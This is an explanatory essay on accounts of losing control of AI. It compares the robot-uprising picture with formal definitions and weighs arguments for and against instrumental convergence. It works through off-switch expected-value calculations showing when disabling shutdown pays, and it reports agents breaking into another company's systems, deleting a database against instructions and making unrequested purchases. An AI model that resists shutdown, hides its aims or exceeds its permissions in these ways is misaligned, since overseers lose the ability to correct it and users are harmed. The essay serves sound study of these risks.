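# The robot-uprising picture of AI risk and other accounts of how humans could lose control

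## The robot-uprising picture and the meaning of loss of control

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, or can no longer steer what matters to them. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the scientific evidence, some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. Most people know the idea from films and novels as the robot-uprising picture, in which a powerful, hostile machine suddenly turns on humanity and fights it openly. Many researchers dispute this picture, including some who expect a catastrophe by another route. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejected this "stereotyped image" in 2019.

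The robot-uprising picture still shapes both sides of the public argument about AI. In July 2026 it became known that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Star reported in *'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) that some people called it "Skynet Day", after the machine in the *Terminator* films. In September, Rich Lowry used the same films to reassure readers, arguing in his Daily News column *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026) that people who have seen how the story ends are unlikely to be foolish enough to give a machine that kind of power. The same month, the R Street Institute, a think tank, published an op-ed by Steven Greenhut titled *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*.

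### Six claims in one picture

The robot-uprising picture bundles together claims that a person could accept or reject one at a time:

- There is one machine mind, which acts as a single agent.
- It wakes up: at some moment it becomes conscious or acquires a will of its own.
- It is hostile to humans.
- It attacks suddenly.
- The attack is an open war, with robots on one side.
- Humans matter enough to be the enemy, and they can fight back.

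Not all of the best-known stories contain all of these elements. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Its robots are a multitude of workers made of artificial flesh, with no single mind in charge. They revolt after a scientist alters the temperament of some of them, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. Well before the revolt, robots have taken over human work and people have stopped having children.

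HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no army and shows no hatred. It kills four of the five men aboard after two of them discuss disconnecting it, and the survivor shuts it down by hand. Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), comes closest to the full set. It is a military computer network that becomes intelligent, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines until a human resistance defeats it. (The film explains its motive in a few lines of dialogue.)

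Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, worried that people might lose control of machines before Skynet was invented. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Turing took the idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the machines never take control.

Lowry's argument shows why it helps to consider the claims separately. If nobody ever gives an AI system command of nuclear weapons, that rules out one way open war could start. But a system could still obtain access nobody meant to give it, and a society could still hand over its decisions a few at a time because each step is convenient.

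### Agents, goals and misalignment

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. UN News (2026) describes agents as systems that can plan their own work, use software tools, write code and finish complicated jobs with little or no human supervision. For example, an agent can search for a flight, pay for it and put it in the calendar, rather than just recommending one as a chatbot would.

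A goal here means an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system has feelings. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) compare this usage to saying that a corporation "wants" to maximise shareholder value, which nobody takes to mean that it is conscious. They apply the word to AI systems whose behaviour is directed enough towards an outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines the relevant abilities, including deception, by observable outputs and their effects. On these definitions, a system could deceive its overseers, in the sense of systematically producing false beliefs in them, without awakening or having any inner life.

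Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. It can arise when developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want, such as good ratings instead of accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review, describes a study in which people with limited time rated summaries written by an AI system. Training on those ratings made the summaries more convincing but less true, and the raters believed quotations that the system had invented.

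Misalignment can also arise when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin, but nobody could tell until then. Neither experiment involved malice, so the claim that misaligned systems would be hostile needs its own evidence.

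### Control of a machine and control of one's affairs

"Loss of control" can mean that people fail to constrain an AI system or that they lose what they care about. Either can happen without the other. Engineers might fail to stop a runaway program that does little damage, or every program in a country might run as its owner intended while citizens can no longer get a fair trial or a living wage. Chin and colleagues found that most writing on the subject concerns the failure to constrain an AI system. It often implies that the other loss would follow, without explaining how.

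They start instead from what people are trying to do. A farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, so control over the fields is only part of what the farmer needs. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would be met anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Winning the lottery doesn't count either, because it depends on luck and no honest player can do it reliably.

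Four things have to be in place, and one of their examples, a delivery company, can illustrate them all. The company must be able to set and reset goals. If bad weather closes a road, it has to choose another form of transport, or delay or cancel the delivery. It also needs a working control loop, which is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. In this case, the company finds out that the road is closed, chooses a response and sends the drivers new instructions.

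The next requirement is what the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the surroundings. A company with one truck and one usable road lacks it, however good its managers are. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The company depends on its drivers wanting to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar after work.

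Chin and colleagues express the relation between goals and means as a simple formula. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for pursuing it, such as a machine, an organisation or a whole profession. The function *f(g, s)* returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of a goal *g* if *f(g, s)* returns "yes" for at least one system available to them. Control therefore depends on the goal and the person. The company can control its delivery times without controlling how each driver takes a bend.

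AI can damage any of the four requirements without gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. When courts receive more of it than they can sift, people with a just claim lose a dependable way of pressing it, but no machine gains the power they lost. The robot-uprising picture can't cover this case, because in a war one side's loss is the other side's gain.

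The definition is so broad that a blizzard that defeats a heating system counts as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible. They leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be judged in context. Their account is therefore good for tracing how control fails but much weaker for separating a nuisance from a catastrophe. Some writers object that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues reply that control comes in degrees and at different levels. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can move the flock without directing each sheep. This reply seems right, so any claim about loss of control has to specify who has lost it and over what.

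### Where other definitions draw the line

Official definitions mostly concern control of the AI system itself. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for cases where people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition requires the loss of control to last.

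The *International AI Safety Report* sets a higher bar. Its 2025 edition defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left unclear whether a situation counts if recovery is possible but extremely difficult and costly. Such a situation clearly qualifies under the 2026 edition, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

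The 2025 edition also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. The 2026 edition discusses only the active form as loss of control and covers some passive cases under human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms in its definition and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

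The 2026 edition names three conditions for the active form. An AI system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. In February 2026, the report assessed existing systems as not capable enough to meet the first condition. By September, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, was describing the Hugging Face break-in as a case in which a real system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

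Stix and colleagues proposed grades in place of a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- *Deviation* covers limited harm that people can easily contain. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
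- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery takes a long time.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, as extinction would.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict. None fell into the lowest grade, deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control proper.

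The deleted database shows how far apart the definitions are. The EU code, read literally, includes it, because nobody could reliably direct the system at that moment. The *International AI Safety Report* excludes it under either wording, because stopping the system was easy. Chin and colleagues would count it as a low-level loss of some control over one of the company's goals. Much of the disagreement over whether loss of control "has already happened" is likewise about definitions, so more evidence about the incident would not resolve it.

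The chart by Stix and colleagues is less useful for the slower accounts of catastrophe, because it cannot show a loss that is mild in any given year but irreversible. They used the same estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. They do warn, however, that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can identify the moment when control was lost.

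### Two questions for comparing the pictures

Because the definitions differ, accounts of catastrophe are easier to compare by who or what acts in them and what part humans play.

Loss of control could come from a single machine, as in the robot-uprising picture, but also from many AI systems with no common plan, from the people who build and deploy them, or from a process such as market competition that would run much the same way whoever took part. An *AI takeover*, in which AI systems themselves gain decisive power over humans, is only one kind of loss of control. The example of the swamped courts involves no takeover, since the damage is the sum of what many people do when they use a tool for their own ends.

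The role of humans varies just as much. Humans are the *enemy* if the machine's aim is to defeat them. They are an *obstacle* if they stand in the way of some other aim, as HAL's crew did once they considered disconnecting it. They are *raw material* if a system takes the land, energy or matter they live on, and *bystanders* if they are harmed without being anyone's or anything's target. They may also be *participants no longer needed* if an institution that once depended on their work or consent now does without it. In *R.U.R.*, humans are already unnecessary to production when the robots declare them the enemy.

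## Is it anthropomorphic to expect machines to seek power?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human motives or feelings to something without good evidence that it has them. Critics of the robot-uprising picture often accuse it of this. They argue that because humans want to survive, and many want to be in charge, people imagine that a clever machine would want the same. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer then working at Facebook, made this case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), writing that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world.

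Their argument has four steps:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means and does not set the goal.
- Animals have drives to survive and to dominate because natural selection favoured those drives.
- AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct.
- AI systems will therefore serve whatever goals people set for them, and will not try to dominate people of their own accord.

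Zador and LeCun expected people to turn AI into weapons, and they worried about lost jobs and rising inequality. But they wrote that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a world war, the robots would remain under human command.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Many people who fear AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, accept the first step. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called his version the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. But he took it as a warning, because if intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring kindness or wisdom either, and a very capable system might have no goal except to calculate the digits of pi.

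For the second step, Zador and LeCun looked at other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. This is fair evidence that intelligence alone does not make an animal domineering. It has less bearing on self-preservation, since a solitary orangutan still flees from danger. It also leaves open whether something other than natural selection could produce similar behaviour, just as aeroplanes fly without having evolved.

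The third step is true in the ordinary sense that companies design and train AI systems, although some researchers argue that competition between those systems already amounts to natural selection.

The last step is the weakest. It depends on people giving a system the goal they intend, which the trainers of the coin-collecting agent failed to do. Also, a system with no built-in goal of surviving might still act to keep running, because it cannot finish its task if it is shut down.

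### Self-preservation as a means to an end

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to share certain instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares such agents to drivers with many different destinations, nearly all of whom stop for fuel.

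Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented an early version of the argument in a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is turned off, so it would rate any action that lets people turn it off very badly. More computers and energy would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason not to take them from someone else. It would also protect its goal from being changed, because its future self would then work for something other than chess. Omohundro predicted that a powerful robot like this would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful.

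Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge like hunger. He pointed out that people with many different aims file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do so. A machine could likewise preserve itself because doing so serves its goals, without feeling any urge to survive. Bostrom listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: continued existence, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

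Some of the resulting behaviour would be unlike anything seen in animals. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, and Bostrom thought that the survival of its goals would matter more than the survival of its "body". Such a system might not resist deletion if a successor with the same goals took over, but it might resist even a small edit to those goals. HAL's pleading as the astronaut disconnects it is a poor guide to how this kind of program would respond to deletion or editing.

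An early objection, made in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), was that the chess robot makes no sense because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its designers defined. More computing power would not enable such a program to defend its power supply, because that is not a move in chess. This is correct about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can send messages, run code and spend money, because interfering with its own shutdown may be one of its available moves.

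*AI prediction case study 5*, which assessed Omohundro's forecast, separated the claim that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely *would*. It found strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. Much of the later dispute is about whether the stronger one is also justified.

### The indifferent paperclip maker

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, attacked anthropomorphism as fiercely as LeCun did. Bostrom quotes his example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that the woman was inherently attractive, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. Yudkowsky argued that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so nobody should expect a nonhuman mind to share human motives.

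Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion to LeCun's. He argued that a mind without human motives has no concern for people. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, adding that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. In a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on his blog, Yudkowsky put the same idea in economic terms, saying that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a system that maximises paperclips.

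In the paperclip example, a system far more capable than any human has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. No number is enough, so it can always use more metal, energy and factories. People may try to switch it off or change its goal, and their bodies and farmland contain matter it could use. As Bostrom wrote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Like the robot-uprising picture, this scenario involves a single powerful agent, but it doesn't require the agent to awaken or become hostile.

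A more modest goal would not necessarily be safe. Bostrom considered a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain that there were 32. It would stop only if counting had some drawback for it or if it had something better to do.

Bostrom also limited the argument. Unlimited expansion makes sense for an agent that has no serious rivals and can gather resources with very little effort. If an agent has competitors of similar strength, or lacks the technology, acquiring more may not be worth the effort.

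Whether anyone would build a system with such a crude goal is a separate question. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has described a system that researchers ask to cure cancer as fast as possible, and which gives everyone tumours to run more trials. The philosopher David Thorstad put this example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). It refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and avoid needless harm. Thorstad argues that language models grasp what people mean far better than the example supposes. This weakens the picture of a genie that takes every wish literally, but it is only weak evidence about conduct, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and still do something else when it is working as an agent.

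### LeCun and Russell argue it out

LeCun's post about the article started a long argument on Facebook, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell opened with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, even though, as Russell stressed, he had put in no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

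LeCun first replied that the danger ends when the coffee arrives, since the robot then has no reason to stay switched on. That is true of fetching one cup of coffee, but not of open-ended work such as making money on the stock market, an example another participant had already raised. LeCun's main objection was that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to include a way of correcting the objective later. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He added that if the safeguards failed, even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a specialised machine built to neutralise it would win.

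Russell answered that people already give machines the wrong objective all the time. The usual method in AI was to fix an objective and optimise it, and Facebook, LeCun's employer, had done this with clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once the bad effects emerged. Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun took it as proof that people notice such mistakes and fix them. Both readings fit the facts, but they differ over whether people will still be able to correct such mistakes when the system is much more capable.

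Another argument, from Zador, was that a robot sent to fetch coffee would be taking a risk if it killed people to protect its errand, because people retaliate. If it were so powerful that it had nothing to fear, it could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell was not reassured, since a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. His reply is convincing about loss of control, but Zador still showed that it takes a further argument to conclude that a robot that resists shutdown would kill everyone.

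Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, summed up the disagreement as one about acceptable risk. He suggested that Zador and LeCun would perhaps be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, but that Russell would not be when the stakes were existential. Bengio also worried that somebody greedy for power might release a dangerous system on purpose, which could happen whatever instincts machines have.

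LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous in 2019, because engineers trained each system in advance and it then carried out its task with no regard to the objective. That point is now outdated, because companies sell agents that plan their own work.

### The off switch in numbers

Made-up figures help show what Russell's example depends on. Suppose a task is worth 1 to a system if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch the system off first. The system can disable the switch, but the time and effort this takes would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.05. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. If it disables the switch, it is sure to finish, and the value is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A system that simply picks the option with the higher expected value disables the switch.

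Now suppose disabling the switch lowers the system's payoff by 0.25, perhaps because designers have added a penalty for tampering or because people are likely to retaliate. Disabling it then yields only 0.75, so the system leaves the switch alone, even though it is no kinder than before and values its survival no differently.

In the third case, the cost is again 0.05, but the system no longer knows that its task is good. It treats a shutdown as evidence that its action is harmful. In the simplest version, people try to use the switch only when finishing the task would do harm, which counts as −1. Leaving the switch alone still yields 0.80, because the harmful action never happens. Disabling it yields 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.55.

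| Case | Leave the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling costs 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Disabling costs 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Disabling costs 0.05; shutdown means the action is harmful | 0.80 | 0.55 |

One formula covers all three cases. Let *p* be the chance that somebody tries to switch the system off, *c* the value it gives up to disable the switch, and *v* the average value of finishing its task in the cases where somebody would have switched it off. The system does better by disabling the switch when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. In Russell's model *c* is zero and *v* is positive, so any chance of a shutdown is enough to make disabling the switch the better choice.

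LeCun's safeguards and Zador's retaliation both work by raising *c*, but *c* has to rise with the value of the task. If the task is worth 10, then *p* × *v* is 2, and a penalty of 0.25 is no longer a deterrent. A more capable system may also be less vulnerable to retaliation, or may find a way to stay on that the penalty does not cover.

Russell preferred to change *v*. In the debate he argued for systems that remain uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear, rather than systems that optimise a fixed, known objective. Bengio liked this approach. It has a weakness if people sometimes press the switch by mistake, when finishing would in fact have been worth 1. With the same numbers as before, and 0.05 lost by disabling the switch, the system again does better to disable it once it believes that more than 62.5% of shutdowns are mistakes. The protection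 lasts only as long as the system has reason to trust the people at the switch, and a system that is overconfident about its objective will trust them too little.

All of these calculations also depend on the system representing its own shutdown, comparing plans by their results and acting on the comparison. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing AI models do anything like this.

### Coffee without world domination

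Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she pointed out that a person who goes to fetch coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She suspects people fall for the idea because chatbots use language so well, since nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will try to stay switched on to finish a video.

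Mitchell is right about people, but they do pursue modest instrumental goals when fetching coffee, such as bringing money and looking before they cross the road. They stop there because further precautions would be a nuisance and because they care about other things more than coffee. Thorstad similarly observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. So Mitchell's objection counts against the claim that every intelligent agent would seek power without limit, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about systems that lack these other concerns or hold them too weakly. Sora is a different case because a program that only produces videos cannot take any action that would affect its own shutdown.

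Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, raises a deeper objection in the same article. He belongs to the enactive school, which traces thinking to how living things maintain themselves. A cell has to take in nutrients to rebuild its parts and maintain the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. If it fails, it falls apart, so things can be good or bad for it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, since the words it produces do not help hold it together. Di Paolo argues that to care about survival, an artificial system would need a body (not necessarily a human-shaped one) whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world, and which could fail at any time.

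Such a machine would put its own existence before its owner's tasks. Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works and might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. On this view, self-preservation can't begin as a subgoal. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, believes it can. He told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

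Di Paolo describes what it would take for survival to matter *to* a machine, and his account is a good reason to reject Hinton's remark, in a 2025 lecture, that AI systems "want to survive like we do". But Russell's coffee robot need not care about anything in Di Paolo's sense. If it disables the switch because that plan scores higher, people still can't use the switch. The charge of anthropomorphism holds against claims about a machine's feelings, but predictions about its behaviour have to be judged on other evidence.

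### How many goals favour power?

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, later wrote of the 2019 exchange in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Russell had shown that resisting shutdown can be the best plan, and Zador had replied that it usually isn't. Turner thought they should have debated how likely seeking power is to be optimal in a particular environment, given some beliefs about what the agent's objective might be.

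In 2021 Turner and several colleagues proved theorems on this question, which Thorstad explains and criticises. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in state *s*:

*Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*

*R(s)* is the reward for the present state, and *V\*(s, γ)* is the highest total reward that any plan starting there could collect. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *E* is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R(s)* excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

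Turner and colleagues then asked what happens if the same rewards go to different states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to them in any order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would have the highest reward in one order in a hundred. The theorems make this idea precise for much more complicated environments. When one choice leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, it is the better choice under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the other is. Because shutdown usually leaves just one future, avoiding it is better under most arrangements.

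This generalizes Russell's observation, but Thorstad identifies three gaps in the argument from the theorems to a catastrophe. One is that an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources to the detriment of others. An agent might want to keep its options open, as people do, without wanting it enough to destroy anyone.

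Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more possible futures than the rest of the environment, so by the same counting argument most agents should go there and stay. Adding a Dreamland would then be an easy remedy for the danger. But if agents would recognize that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what they do.

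Thorstad also objects that training does not assign rewards at random. If the values of someone who helps an old lady across the street were shuffled, they might prefer to rob her. That doesn't mean they were lucky to turn out decent, because their upbringing made decent values far more likely. The objection is sound, so no theorem of this kind can establish how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown. But the objection is reassuring only to the extent that training works well, and Thorstad assumes that training will improve as systems become more capable.

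In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, grants the randomness for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. He distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

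He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Every way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia would like it. The numbers are random and independent, and no outcome has an advantage in advance. Sia chooses whichever option has the highest expected value. Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several rounds of choice, three biases appear:

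- *Towards keeping choices open.* Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.
- *Towards keeping its desires.* Suppose Sia can keep its desires and choose between two outcomes later, or change them in a way that commits it to a third. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of the first two in two cases out of three.
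- *Towards leaving less to chance.* An option with many possible results averages good and bad together and ends up near the middle. A certain result is more likely to be the very best (or the very worst).

Gallow found no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. A bias towards keeping choices open can even work against survival. If playing a round of Russian roulette leads to a further choice and declining ends the game, the bias favours playing. A bias can also make an action more likely while leaving it unlikely overall. People asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever pick either.

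Gallow's results weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default, but much depends on the situations he chose. Money and energy are useful because they widen later choices, so the first bias would apply to an agent that could easily acquire them. Gallow told critics that the assumption to dispute was his way of spreading probability over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. Nobody can answer that by reasoning alone, because the relevant distribution is whatever developers' training methods produce, not a random draw from all conceivable goals.

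### Could competition between AI systems breed selfishness?

The third step of Zador and LeCun's argument, that AI did not go through natural selection, may also stop being true. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, some do better than others, and new versions inherit features from successful old ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to produce selfish AI systems.

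Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet the three conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, modify or withdraw, so the two philosophers regard AI as domesticated and expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army might breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

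One difficulty is that a system might understand the selection process and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. That answers Hendrycks, but it would not help developers whose system had acquired the trait in some other way. (Training also selects among behaviours, and it could reward gaining influence without anyone intending it.)

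Maarten Boudry is more optimistic about markets than this reasoning warrants. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on his joint paper with Friederich, Boudry (2025) points out that flying became much safer in a fiercely competitive industry because passengers want safety. But passengers hear about crashes, whereas a company buying an AI agent may be unable to tell whether it would resist correction until someone tries to correct it. In a later essay, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry restates the conclusion that people should not expect self-preservation in AI unless they let it evolve by blind natural selection. The joint paper cannot support so broad a claim, because it explicitly leaves out instrumental convergence.

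They agree with Hendrycks only if AI systems "go feral", as cats do when they escape and choose their own mates. For that to happen, the systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies would have to vary in ways that they pass on. (Most computer viruses spread but do not mutate.) The copies would also have to compete for scarce resources such as computing time and money. And the selection would have to be blind, which it would not be if intelligent systems planned their own successors. In such a population, the versions that evaded deletion and took resources from others would leave the most copies. Humans trying to delete the copies would then face something much closer to an enemy than the paperclip maker is, even if no single machine was in charge and no designer had intended any hostility.

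## Whether The Terminator is a fair comparison

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe dislike comparisons with *The Terminator* because they think the film blames the danger on a machine's hatred. On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. She replied that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone with those stories in mind would find the subject ridiculous. In 2018, the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneous malice a "cartoon fear". His guest, Yudkowsky, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said that nobody sensible expected computer chips to start wanting to hurt people for no reason.

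skluug, a pseudonymous writer, quoted these remarks in 2022 and argued that they get the film wrong. Skynet attacks to protect itself, which is an instrumental motive. For skluug, the case for worrying about AI comes down to two claims: people may build AI that is more powerful than they are, and it may not share their goals. Both are also premises of the film.

### Skynet's motive

The dialogue mostly supports this reading. In *The Terminator*, the resistance fighter Kyle Reese describes a network of defence computers "trusted to run it all". He says it got smart and "saw all people as a threat". In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed android gives a longer account. Skynet takes over strategic defence from humans, learns fast and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and "try to pull the plug". Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill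 its enemies in America.

Neither speech mentions hatred. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine character calls humanity a plague. Only the second film mentions an attempted shutdown. In the first, Reese never explains what people were a threat *to*. Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, took him to mean that Skynet had some instruction to eliminate threats and applied it to everyone. On that reading, Skynet was acting on a badly specified goal rather than self-preservation, and would have attacked even if nobody had tried to shut it down. In the second film, the operators might have avoided the war by not attempting the shutdown.

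Critics have a better case against Skynet's awakening. The android says Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m., but a system could resist shutdown without any such moment. The same speech gives humans a role that the robot-uprising picture usually leaves out. Before Skynet goes online, the military's bombers fly without crews, using computers from the company that built Skynet, and have a perfect record. People then give Skynet control of the weapons, apparently because that record has led them to trust the machines.

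### Time travel, robots and a fair fight

Most of the first film is about a cyborg sent back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother. skluug concedes that this is absurd, but points out that people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are not asking about time travel.

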